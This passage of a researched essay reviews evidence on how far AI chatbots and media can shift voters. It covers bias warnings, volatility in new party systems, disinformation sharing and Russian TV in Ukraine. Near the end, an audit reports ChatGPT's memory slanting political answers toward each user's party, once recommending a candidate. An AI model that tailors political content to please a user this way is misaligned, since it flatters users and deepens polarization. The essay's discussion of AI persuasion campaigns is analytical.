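Among people who got no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who got the strongest warning of bias against their party, which included a photograph of Sam Altman. That warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. A shorter warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%, but a general notice that AI can be biased made no clear difference. People seem to have discounted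 the chatbot because it appeared to favor the other party, not just because it might be wrong.

The warning worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans. Its effect also didn't clearly depend on affective polarization, trust in AI or how much people said they knew about the topic. The researchers measured affective polarization with three statements, including one about wanting to stop seeing a friend who turned out to support the other party.

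These comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The strong warning weakened persuasion by 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.09. If it had worked twice as well on Democrats as on Republicans, the study would have missed the difference almost three times in four. The comparisons also show only who responds to a warning, not whether strong partisans move less than weak ones in an ordinary conversation.

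Warned participants wrote and argued more but weren't more dismissive. They seem to have taken the conversation seriously and tried harder to resist persuasion. In the transcripts that Chen and colleagues analyzed, people changed their minds less when the chatbot challenged or rebutted them more. A chatbot probably rebuts more when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that rebuttals backfire.

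### A chatbot from a rival country

Distrust of a chatbot doesn't always make it less persuasive. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans they would talk to a new chatbot, either DiscoveryAI from the US or ZhengheAI from China. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media. People trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's intentions less before the conversation, but they thought it just as capable.

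Participants' views moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, whichever label they saw. The study had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so some of this movement may have happened anyway. For example, people who give an extreme first answer often give a milder one the second time.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the label. The researchers tested whether the labels' effects differed by less than 0.28 standard deviations, which is about 5 points, or half of the total movement. A 28% reduction, like the one from the bias warning, would have been only 3 points. Their Bayesian analysis favored no difference by about 12 to 1, but their method tends to do that even when there is a small real difference.

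Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, a belief that one's own national group is exceptional and doesn't get the recognition it deserves. People who scored higher on it moved less, whichever label they saw, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how far people moved, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. The researchers had instead predicted that collective narcissism would make people resist the Chinese chatbot in particular, which it didn't. A researcher who runs five tests of effects that don't exist has a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" result, so this finding needs replication before campaigns or regulators rely on it.

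### Does trust in AI predict persuasion?

Trust in a chatbot's competence may work differently from trust in its good intentions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence and emotional trust in it predicted shifts in confidence in opposite directions. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that among people who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese chatbot, those who thought it more capable moved further, and those who thought it more caring and honest moved less. Neither kind of trust predicted movement among people who discussed social media with the supposedly American chatbot.

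The link between believing a chatbot is honest and being harder to persuade is more likely a statistical artifact than a causal effect. People who rate a chatbot as competent probably tend to rate it as honest too, and an analysis that includes two such similar ratings can easily give them opposite signs by chance.

The chatbot's perceived objectivity predicted movement more consistently, in three of Liu and colleagues' four groups. But the researchers asked about objectivity after the conversation, so people may have called the chatbot objective because it had persuaded them. The bias warnings are better evidence because researchers assigned them at random. They show that lowering trust in a chatbot's neutrality makes it less persuasive, but nobody has shown that people who generally trust AI are easier to move.

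### Can a chatbot harden people's views?

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that some people moved away from a chatbot's position. In 2024 they asked Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defense, on an eight-point scale. Participants then talked to a neutral chatbot, one that stressed pacifist values and favored cuts, or one that stressed economic conservatism and favored an increase. All three used the same accurate facts.

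On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favored. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favoring cuts resisted it, as did over half of the liberals who talked to the one favoring an increase. The researchers say these people reinforced their original positions, and attribute this to a clash between the chatbot's values and the person's own. That is a different claim from saying that people with extreme views become more entrenched.

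Some people answer the same question slightly differently each time, so counting those who moved away from the chatbot's position overstates backlash unless researchers subtract the share who would have moved anyway. The final sample was also small, at 336 people, after 178 others dropped out, failed to finish or had connection problems. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to quit, the remaining participants would not represent everyone who started. Coppock's larger collection of experiments found no backlash, and people whom DiGiuseppe and Robison had warned about ChatGPT still moved towards its position. A hostile audience is therefore more likely to move less than to move away from the chatbot's position.

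### If trust in AI divides along party lines

Polarization might protect voters by giving them a reason to distrust the chatbot. This has already begun on both sides in the United States. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, and President Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Some left-wing activists are urging people to stop using ChatGPT, partly because of political donations by AI companies and their executives. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of Americans and Britons, found that political contact by AI instead of a human affected Americans' reactions more the further left they were, though in much the same direction across the political spectrum.

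Distrust of this kind can't explain much of the difference between countries. If every Canadian in Lin and colleagues' experiment had read the strong warning, and it had worked as well as in the American study, the gap between opposite chatbots would have fallen from 10 points to about 7, still well above the American gap of 2.9. To explain the full difference, distrust of AI would need to be far stronger than a single warning can make it, or to combine with other causes.

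Distrust of AI could still change who benefits. Suppose two equally large camps send chatbots to each other's voters, and each would normally win over 5% of the people it talks to. If only Red voters distrust AI, and distrust reduces persuasion by 28%, Blue wins over 3.6% of the Red voters it reaches, while Red still wins over 5% of the Blue voters. If each camp reaches a tenth of the other's voters, Red gains a net 0.07 percentage points of the total vote, even though there is less persuasion overall.

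Distrust also blocks accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold, so their warnings protected mistaken beliefs. A party that teaches its supporters to ignore chatbots makes them harder for its rivals to manipulate, but it also makes their mistaken beliefs harder to correct.

This protection depends on voters identifying with a party. The warnings that worked told Democrats and Republicans that ChatGPT favored the other side, while the general notice about bias had no effect. In a country where few people identify with a party, a politician trying to discredit a rival's chatbot this way would have fewer loyalties to appeal to.

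## Are voters in new or unstable party systems easier to move?

Voters in young party systems change their minds during campaigns more often than Americans do, and new parties seem to lose supporters easily. There is much less evidence that a given message wins more votes there than in an old democracy, and the largest set of field experiments in newer democracies found almost no effect. Electoral volatility is a poor measure of how easily voters can be persuaded, because it rises when parties split or vanish even if no voter has changed their mind.

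### Why instability might matter

People usually build a party identity over years, often starting from their parents' loyalties and strengthening it each time they vote. Where parties come and go, fewer voters have a lasting attachment, because new parties have had little time to build loyalty and voters lose their attachment to parties that disappear.

Voters without a party attachment get less help from party cues, so more of them decide late, when campaigns are busiest. They also know less about the parties. In the earlier formula, five new facts give w = 0.05 for a voter who has 95 facts and w = 0.5 for a voter who has five. The same message should therefore move more votes in a new party system.

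*Persuasion*, a review of research on persuasive messages (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), describes a similar pattern in a study of television ads for a new yogurt brand. One more ad a week had as much effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the brand. The effect on households that had tried it was a fifth as large and could have been zero.

Weak party loyalty and lack of information are separate reasons why voters might be easy to persuade, and an American study supports the second. In *voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election and found that voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. If that holds elsewhere, voters in a new party system should become harder to persuade as they get to know the parties,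 even if they never become loyal to one, and voters in an old party system should be just as easy to persuade about an unfamiliar candidate.

### Mexico's 2006 campaign

In July 2006 the conservative Felipe Calderón won the Mexican presidency by about 0.6 percentage points over Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing candidate who had led for much of the campaign. Greene (2008), in *Campaign Effects in New Democracies*, argues that persuasion caused most of the swing between the candidates and played a major part in Calderón's win. Greene (2011), in *Campaign Persuasion and Nascent Partisanship in Mexico's New Democracy*, argues that weak party attachments and low political knowledge magnified the effects of unequal media spending.

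Only part of this explanation concerns the voters. American presidential candidates spend about equally on media, so their messages largely cancel out, while Calderón's party had much more television exposure than its rivals. Americans might have moved too if one side had been on television far more than the other. Mexico later gave its election authority control over the parties' broadcast advertising. The authority now divides airtime using a formula that includes each party's past vote share.

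Panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, found that Mexicans were more likely to change their preferred candidate during the campaign. The table gives the share who did.

| | United States 2008 | Mexico 2006 | Mexico 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7% | 30% | 33% |
| People who identify with a party | 6% | 27% | 30% |
| Independents | 14% | 40% | 40% |

The American interviews were probably closer together in time, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, Mexicans who identified with a party changed candidates about twice as often as American independents, so Mexico's shortage of partisans can't explain the whole gap.

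In Mexico in 2006, 17% of people who identified with a party had done so for two years or less, and 36% for more than eleven years. Among people whose opinion of their party and its candidate had become much worse, the newer group had about an 80% chance of moving to another party during the campaign, compared with about 30% for the most established group.

About 15% of Mexicans who kept the same party identity throughout the campaign changed their vote preference, compared with more than 60% of those who switched from one party to another. This comparison is partly circular. Most people who changed both had moved to the party they now planned to vote for, so their stated party identity may have mostly reflected their vote choice. The number of years someone has identified with a party is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the campaign.

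*Do Campaigns Matter (in New Democracies)?*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that researchers have underestimated how many Latin Americans identify with a party, because surveys often ask first whether someone identifies with any party, which makes it easy to say no. It also argues that Latin American partisans resist unwelcome information much as partisans elsewhere do, and that campaigns mostly help them find the candidate who fits their existing views. Polls can therefore shift in the last month as voters return to their usual party, without a campaign having converted them.

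### Friends and neighbors in Brazil

Baker, Ames and Renno (2006), in *Social Context and Campaign Volatility in New Democracies*, studied Brazil's 2002 elections. They also start from young parties with weak cues and few roots among voters, but they attribute much of the movement in vote choice to the people voters know. They argue that citizens in such systems rely heavily on persuasive information from their immediate surroundings, including the people they talk to and their neighborhoods. Baker, Ames and Rennó (2020), in *Persuasive Peers*, studied the same subject across Latin America.

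Conversations between friends can multiply a campaign's effect. If every ten converts together persuade two friends, and those friends persuade others at the same rate, ten converts eventually become 12.5. Conversations can also undo the effect, because a voter whose friends all support the other side will hear the case against the message within days.

Automated accounts posing as local people could try to draw on a voter's trust in neighbors, which a private chatbot can't do. They would probably be less effective where most political talk happens face to face.

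### Independent television in Russia

When Russians elected their parliament, the Duma, in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and it reached three-quarters of the population. Among places with similar measured characteristics, chance largely determined which ones could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared places with and without the channel and found that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

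These are large effects, but many people watched NTV for months. The persuasion rate allows for this. It is the share of people who change their behavior among those who receive a message and aren't already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula is:

**persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) ÷ (e₁ − e₀) ÷ (1 − y₀)**

Here y₁ is the share of people who act as the message urges in the group that could receive it, and y₀ is the share in the comparison group. e₁ and e₀ are the shares of those two groups that actually received it. Dividing by the difference in exposure adjusts for people who never saw the message, and dividing by 1 − y₀ excludes people who would have acted that way anyway.

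Opposition parties won 17.0% of the vote where people could receive NTV and 10.7% where they couldn't. Exposure to the channel was 47 percentage points higher in places that could receive it. Dividing the 6.3-point difference in vote share by that difference in exposure, and then by the 89.3% of voters who didn't choose opposition parties in places without NTV, gives a persuasion rate of about 15%.

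DellaVigna and Gentzkow publish a rate of only 7.7% because they also count people who didn't vote. If turnout was 60% in places with NTV and 63.8% in places without it, which is close to the national figure, the opposition won the votes of 10.2% of eligible voters in places with the channel and 6.8% in places without it. The formula then gives just under 8%.

The table compares Russia with studies of American news media. In the Washington Post study, researchers gave randomly chosen people in Virginia a free subscription and later asked how they had voted for governor.

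| Message | Exposure gap (points) | Effect on support (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTV, Russia 1999 | 47 | 6.3 | 7.7% |
| Fox News, United States 2000 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 11.6% |
| *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| *Denver Post* endorsement of Gore, 2000 | 100 | 3.1 | 6.5% |
| Free *Washington Post*, Virginia 2005 | 94 | 11.2 | 19.5% |

The Russian persuasion rate is in the middle of the American ones. If voters in new party systems were much easier to persuade, it should have been higher. But the messages differed in strength and length, so one Russian election can't settle the question. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that persuasion rates depend on the quality of the message and on what people believed beforehand.

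Chatbots can be compared on roughly the same scale. If each chatbot in Lin and colleagues' experiments produced half the gap in stated votes, the pro-Carney and pro-Trzaskowski chatbots persuaded about 7% of the people not already on their side, and the pro-Harris one about 3%. The Canadian and Polish rates are close to NTV's, but they are based on what people said a few minutes after the chat about how they would vote, whereas NTV's is based on real votes.

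Those experiments give little support to the idea that a young party system makes voters easier to persuade. Canada's party system is more than a century old and Poland's dates from the end of communist rule in 1989, yet the persuasion effects in the two countries were almost identical.

### The party that was a few months old

The strongest Russian evidence for the instability argument is the rise of Unity, the government's party, which its backers had created only months before the election. In surveys reported in the web appendix to Enikolopov and colleagues' article, before the election 11% of respondents with a stated preference intended to vote for Unity, and afterwards 28% said they had. Unity's official result was about 23%, so some respondents may have misreported their vote, but the new party had clearly gained a lot of support quickly.

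Unity also seems to have lost support easily. Its national result and NTV's effect imply that it won about 30% where people couldn't receive the channel and 21% where they could. Dividing the 8.9-point difference by the difference in NTV viewing between the two areas gives a loss of about 19 points among viewers, or more than 60% of those who would otherwise have voted for Unity. The same rough calculation for Fox News, which raised the Republican vote by 0.4 points, suggests that the Democrats lost about a quarter of their potential voters among the people it reached.

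Neither calculation allows for turnout, and the Fox figure rests on a tiny difference in votes, but the comparison suggests that NTV's viewers were no easier to win over to the opposition than Americans were to the party Fox favored. They were much easier to turn against the party they had been about to choose. Attack messages may be a larger risk in a new party system than messages promoting a party, because a party with no long-standing supporters has few voters who will ignore attacks on it.

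### Facts about politicians changed few votes

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a much broader test. Seven research teams agreed to run similar field experiments in developing countries and to publish the combined result whatever it was. Six went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The researchers gave individual voters accurate, nonpartisan information about politicians by flyer, text message or video within two months of an election.

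Most teams first asked voters what they already believed, so they could tell good news from bad. In Benin, for example, they asked whether a representative took part in parliamentary sessions more or less than colleagues did. Some voters then learned the true answer. The researchers expected support for the politician to rise if the answer was better than voters had thought and to fall if it was worse.

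On average, neither good nor bad news clearly changed the share of people voting for the incumbent. Good news raised it by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from about −2 to 3. Bad news raised it by an estimated 0.4 points, the opposite of what was expected, with a range from about −3 to 3.5. The combined study covered 24,007 observations and would probably have detected a change of 5 percentage points. A planned experiment in India never took place, but it would have needed to find an effect of at least 17 points to make the overall result for good news clear.

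The voters had something to learn, since their beliefs about politicians had almost no relation to the politicians' records (a correlation of only 0.05). But the information didn't change how honest or hard-working they thought politicians were. The campaigns seem to have failed to change people's beliefs, so the results don't show whether changed beliefs would change votes.

The researchers had also predicted that information would work best on voters who shared neither a party nor an ethnic group with the politician. Testing this prediction comes close to directly testing the claim that weak attachments make people persuadable. They found no difference in the information's effect by party ties, ethnic ties or ties based on favors. They may have missed moderate differences, but they should have detected a large one.

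These results don't rule out persuasion by an AI campaign, which would argue for one side and answer objections. In some of the six experiments, many people had trouble understanding the information, and a flyer offers no further explanation. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were much more persuasive in Canada and Poland when they used facts, so the same facts may be more persuasive in a conversation. But Dunning and colleagues asked people how they had voted, which is a harder test than asking them to rate candidates straight after a chat.

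A few results suggested larger effects. Three teams also gave people the information in a public setting, where neighbors learned it together. Good news then had a large effect, though one experiment accounted for most of it. In Mexico, official precinct results showed that the information raised incumbents' vote share, but by less where the reported misconduct was greater. The Mexican team trusted these results more than its survey because many people found the survey's secret-ballot method confusing.

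American campaigns do no better than those in the Dunning experiments. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 0.13 points in general elections, so the Dunning experiments give no reason to think that voters in new democracies are easier to move by ordinary means. They also found that American voters are easier to move when no party label guides them. Weak party ties don't seem to have had that effect in the Dunning experiments, perhaps because something else guided the voters.

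### Other loyalties can replace party identity

Voters who identify weakly with parties may still have firm reasons for their vote. One possibility is vote buying, in which a party worker, often called a broker, offers money, food or help in return for support. A family that depends on a broker for a job or medical care has a practical reason to keep that broker's party in power, and a chatbot's argument about economic policy doesn't change that.

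A one-time gift binds voters much less, because they can accept it and still vote as they like by secret ballot. Greene (2021), in *Campaign Effects and the Elusive Swing Voter in Modern Machine Politics*, questions whether vote buying works and uses theories of voting behavior to argue that ordinary partisan campaigns matter. If Greene is right, campaigns may still be able to persuade poor voters who receive gifts.

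Ethnic loyalty can outlast any party. Voters who want someone from their own group in power can switch parties at every election without ever considering a rival group's candidate. These voters would look unstable in the official results but would hardly respond to an AI campaign for a rival group's candidate. They might respond to one about which candidate best represents their own group.

Personal ties can also make voters harder to persuade. In a Brazilian city council race in 2008, a very high proportion of people knew both politicians and activists personally. These ties often had more influence than people's closest discussion partners on what they learned from the campaign and whether they voted. Someone who knows a candidate has information that a chatbot can't match. This protection should be strongest in local elections and weakest in presidential ones, where few voters have met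 the candidates.

### What volatility figures mix together

The Pedersen index can't show whether voters are persuadable, because it rises for three reasons: voters move between parties, parties split or vanish, and people start or stop voting. The table below uses an invented country with 1,000 adults. At its last election, parties A and B won 400 votes each and 200 people didn't vote.

| What happens next | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for a new party | Volatility |
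|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 supporters of A switch to B | 240 | 560 | 0 | 20 |
| A splits, and 160 of its supporters follow the breakaway party | 240 | 400 | 160 | 20 |
| The 200 non-voters turn out for a new party | 400 | 400 | 200 | 20 |

The index is 20 in every case, but voters crossed from one side to the other only in the top row. The voters who followed the breakaway party may have stayed loyal to the same local politician.

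Bulgaria's Movement for Rights and Freedoms, which draws much of its support from the country's Turkish minority, split this way in 2024. It won about 17% of the vote in June, and its rival factions won about 11.5% and 7.5% in October. Counting one faction as the old party and the other as new adds about 6.5 points to the index, while counting them together adds only about one point.

Other shifts in the Bulgarian vote happened because parties appeared or collapsed. In 2001 the former tsar, Simeon Saxe-Coburg-Gotha, founded a party that won about 43% of the vote within months, but by 2009 it had about 3%. When a party collapses, its supporters have to find another one or stay home, however firm their opinions. Kolev describes a repeating cycle in which voters punish the governing party by turning to a newcomer, lose faith when it fails in office, and then look for another newcomer, return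 to an older party or stop voting.

An AI campaign might not move many more voters than this cycle already does, even though the cycle makes them look easy to move. If most of a governing party's supporters would have left anyway, a chatbot that urges them to leave changes few votes, even if the party collapses. The campaign could have more effect on which party they support next, especially when several new parties compete for the same disappointed voters.

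Turnout complicates the figures further. In Bulgaria it fell from about half of eligible voters in April 2021 to about a third in June 2024. When that many people stop voting, a party can gain vote share while losing votes. New parties can also bring in people who had not voted before, as research on Slovakia cited by Kolev found. To exploit changes in turnout, an AI campaign would need to be good at getting people to act, which Hackenburg and colleagues found is not the same as being good at changing their opinions.

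An electorate with a low score can also contain persuadable voters. Mexico's party system was fairly stable, with the same three main parties from the transition to democracy in 2000 until the mid-2010s. Yet around 30% of voters changed their preferred candidate within a single campaign. The index misses these changes because it compares one election result with the next.

### Old party systems that have loosened

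Class, religion and ideology once tied Western Europeans to the same parties so firmly that scholars called their party systems "frozen". France's is no longer frozen. Emmanuel Macron founded a party in 2016 and won a parliamentary majority with it the next year, much as Simeon had done in Bulgaria.

But voters in an old party system who have lost their attachment to a party differ from voters who never had one. Many have followed politics for decades, know the leading politicians and have a settled place on the left or right. By the information argument, they should be harder to move than people judging a set of parties for the first time. When they do move, it is probably between parties in the same camp.

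Such small moves can still matter. In the Dutch election of October 2025, the centrist party D66 finished about 0.3 percentage points ahead of Wilders's Party for Freedom. A campaign could have changed which party came first by moving a few voters between D66 and its centrist or left-wing neighbors, without persuading anyone to switch to the radical right. In a two-candidate presidential race, an AI campaign would have had very little opportunity to change these voters' choices.

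Volatility can also differ between elections in the same place. *Making Sense of Turbulent Politics in Multi-Level Europe*, from the Centre on Constitutional Change, describes research on nearly 500 regional elections in Italy, Spain, Germany and Britain. Regional volatility often rose and fell with national volatility, but the link was weaker where regionalist parties were strong, where regional institutions had more autonomy, or where the regional economy was doing better than the national one. So the same people may switch parties in a national election and stay loyal in a regional election a year later, which would be hard to explain if volatility measured how persuadable they are.

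## Can polarization make an electorate more vulnerable?

Polarization can make an electorate more vulnerable to some kinds of campaign even if it makes voters harder to convert. A campaign can exploit hostility without changing anyone's party preference, by giving partisans false stories to spread, getting its own side to vote or convincing the losers that the count was rigged. Small changes can also decide an election when two hostile camps are nearly equal in size. But much of the evidence that hostility makes people vulnerable is correlational, and an American experiment found that reducing partisan dislike didn't change people's willingness to share false news.

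### Resilience to disinformation

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, argue that some countries withstand disinformation better than others. They define disinformation as misleading content produced for profit, political gain or malice. They name seven conditions that weaken a country's resilience and measure each one in 18 Western democracies.

| Condition | What the researchers measured |
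|---|---|
| Polarization | Experts' ratings of how far opinions differ on major issues, and of how differently online outlets present major news |
| Populist communication | Populist parties' share of the vote and its change since 2008, and populism in leaders' speeches |
| Low trust in news | Survey answers about trust in news generally and in the news people use themselves |
| Weak public broadcasting | Public television's market share and public funding |
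| Fragmented audiences | The share of people who use the most popular news source |
| A large advertising market | The number of people online |
| Heavy use of social media for news | Survey answers about reading and sharing news there |

Polarization is on the list because people who strongly dislike the other side may believe only stories that suit their own and dismiss fact-checkers as biased. But the polarization measure covers opinions on issues and the slant of the news, so it is closer to ideological polarization than to dislike.

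They then grouped the countries by their similarity on all seven conditions. Twelve formed a resilient group: Canada, Britain, Ireland, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands and the four Nordic countries in the study. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarized group with low resilience. The United States formed its own group, and the researchers call it the most vulnerable of the 18.

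The AI experiment suggests the opposite, since Canadians moved about three times as far as Americans. Both results can be right, because the framework is about how easily false content spreads through a country, while the experiment measured how far an argument moves someone who has agreed to listen to it.

The grouping doesn't show that polarization matters, because the researchers used polarization to form the groups. In a separate test, they predicted how many people in each country said they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. More people reported such stories where trust in news was lower, social media use was higher and the market was larger. After accounting for these other conditions, slightly fewer people reported them in more polarized countries, though this could be due to chance.

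Humprecht and colleagues suspect the survey question is at fault, because people who believe a false story won't report it as false. Another possible reason is that more polarized countries also trust the news less (the correlation is 0.66). If polarization causes some of that distrust, the analysis counts part of polarization's effect as an effect of trust. Separating the effects of seven conditions is also hard with only 18 countries. When the researchers instead used experts' ratings of how much governments and parties spread disinformation, the association with polarization was in the expected direction, but only populism and social media use clearly predicted the ratings. Those ratings measure politicians' dishonesty more than the public's resistance to it.

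*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) extended the framework to the Visegrád countries (Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia). It found that the link between trust in the media and resilience depends on media capture, broadly the control of news outlets by a government or its allies. Trusting the news protects people less if the government controls it. Polarization could have a similarly mixed effect, because disliking the ruling party may lead people to doubt its propaganda.

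### Partisans who pass on false stories

People who share a false story help a campaign reach voters it couldn't reach on its own. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared three explanations for why people share such stories: they are ignorant or careless, they want to cause disruption, or they want to hurt their political opponents.

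Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* describes a survey of 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018–19, whose answers were matched, with permission, to 2.7 million of their tweets. About 85,000 of the tweets linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of those, or just under 4%, linked to sites known for publishing fake news. People who disliked the other party more were more likely to share such links, and the relationship was strongest among Republicans who disliked Democrats. Political knowledge and a habit of thinking analytically made little difference.

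Dislike of the other party also predicted sharing from mainstream outlets, so the researchers see sharing fake news as an extreme form of ordinary partisan sharing. Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats, and the researchers suggest that the supply of news explains why. They analyzed the tone of more than 500,000 headlines and found that only the pro-Republican fake news sites consistently described Democrats more negatively than Republicans. Democrats could find plenty of unflattering stories about Republicans in mainstream outlets. The researchers add that Trump's presidency was unusual and may have affected what the mainstream press had to report.

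AI could make the problem worse if a shortage of suitable stories limits what partisans share, because it could write damaging stories about any politician, in any style, for either side. It would change little if partisans already have all the material they want. The small share of links that go to fake news sites doesn't show which is the case, because it could mean either that few people want false stories or that mainstream stories usually give partisans what they want.

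Most of this sharing probably reaches people who already agree. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) combines data on the news that 1,308 Twitter users shared with two online experiments on more than 3,300 people. It found that believing one's audience shares one's politics is a key driver of partisan sharing. A false story that spreads this way is unlikely to convert opponents, but it may anger supporters enough to make them vote.

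### Does dislike cause people to share false news?

Osmundsen and colleagues can't show that hostility causes the sharing, and in PsyPost (2021) they say they are reluctant to make strong causal claims. For instance, people who follow politics obsessively might both hate the other party and share a lot of news, in which case reducing their hatred wouldn't change how much they share.

Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, tested this by changing how people felt about the other party. In May 2021, 785 Americans who shared political content on Facebook or Twitter played a game for money with someone they believed supported the other party. The partner, who was fictional, gave the participant $8 twice in one version of the game and nothing in the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to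 share true and false headlines about American politics, on a scale from 1 to 6.

People who met the generous partner scored about 5 points lower on a 100-point measure of affective polarization than those who met the selfish one. The researchers say this reverses roughly six or seven years of its rise in the United States. But people who met the generous partner were no less willing to share false headlines. Their average willingness was 0.12 points higher, which could easily be chance.

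The experiment is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. It changed feelings by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Given the margin of error, a full standard deviation of extra hostility could still raise willingness to share false headlines by about 0.3 points on the six-point scale. Participants also only said what they would share. Most people probably share a false story when something has made them angry, and a survey about old headlines doesn't reproduce that.

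In another experiment, Jenke used the same kind of game to study belief in false claims, and estimated with a statistical model that reducing hostility reduces that belief. Calianos and colleagues reply that the estimate depends on strong assumptions and that the game itself had no clear effect on belief. So far, hostility is a good predictor of who shares false news in the United States, but nobody has shown that reducing hostility would reduce sharing.

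### Russian television in Ukraine

Disinformation also spreads offline (Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, *Beyond online disinformation*). Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, studied a television campaign that moved the two sides of an electorate apart. Russian analog television reached Ukraine from across the border, but hills and other terrain blocked it in some places, so some Ukrainian towns received it clearly while their neighbors received nothing.

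The researchers compared these places in Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014. Both elections took place soon after President Yanukovych abandoned office and Russia annexed Crimea, during a Russian-backed separatist conflict in the east. The researchers used official precinct results and a survey about what people watched, what they thought and how they voted.

Russian television won over voters who had supported pro-Russian candidates in the past. Voters who disliked Russia either didn't respond or moved further from its position. Since the border area had historically voted for pro-Russian candidates, television increased their support overall. The survey suggested that television changed people's attitudes rather than only encouraging existing supporters to vote.

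The overall effect of this kind of message depends on how many people already lean each way. Suppose the broadcasts raise support for pro-Russian parties by 5 points among sympathetic voters and lower it by 2 points among hostile ones. Support then rises by 2.2 points where 60% of voters are sympathetic, but falls by about a quarter of a point where only 25% are. In the second place, the campaign hardly changes the result but still does damage by pushing the two groups 7 points further apart.

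These findings conflict with Coppock's argument that the same information moves people on both sides in the same direction, and with the AI experiments, in which opponents of the chatbot's position moved furthest. One reason may be that Ukrainians could choose what to watch. Voters who disliked Russia probably watched less of its television, so even a persuasive program would have moved few of them. That can't explain why some moved the other way, but distrust of the source may. The broadcasts came from a country that had just seized part of Ukraine, which is a far stronger reason for distrust than a chatbot's possible bias toward the other party.

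An openly partisan AI campaign that people can ignore would probably work more like Russian television than like the AI experiments. Supporters would talk to its chatbot and become more committed, and opponents would stay away. A campaign that hid its purpose might still reach opponents.

### When ChatGPT remembers its users

Chatbots could also reinforce people's existing leanings without any campaign's involvement. Researchers at Princeton tested this in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of political questions from the participant's own account.

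ChatGPT can use its memory of past conversations to tailor its answers. The extension asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer's slant from −3 (most Democratic) to +3 (most Republican). The models weren't told which answers had used memory.

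The researchers asked twice because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so two answers can differ in slant even with the same memory setting. If answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points on average, and two answers from the same setting differed by 0.5, memory would account for only 0.1 points.

The actual figure was about that large: memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference in slant, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT made outright recommendations about whom to support in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on. Memory didn't substantially change the sources or the tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized. The changes were largest for news questions.

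If the shift is the same for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get answers about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than they would without memory. That is a small difference for one answer, but someone who asks about the news every day would get many answers that lean the same way. In surveys cited in the research, between 8% and 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on the question.

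A shift towards the user's party can make an answer more balanced. One Republican in Ohio, whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, asked whom to vote for. The answer leaned Democratic (−1.5) without memory and scored 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory, but a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate (−3) with it. Only the second kind of change, away from balance, clearly feeds polarization, and the average doesn't separate the two.

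The audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on users' opinions, so it can't show that memory polarizes anyone. It covered only one company's chatbot and a small group of volunteers, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves. They call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. In the earlier audit with scripted users, GPT accommodated everyone, and this one does suggest that such accommodation also happens in real accounts.

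### When two camps are nearly equal

Hostility between two large camps can make elections easier to tip even if nobody in either camp would switch sides. In a hypothetical country with 10 million eligible voters, the Red and Blue camps have 4.8 million supporters each, and 400,000 people are undecided. If 70% of each camp votes, and half of the undecided people vote and split evenly, each side gets 3.46 million votes. The table shows how far ahead Red would finish after one small change.

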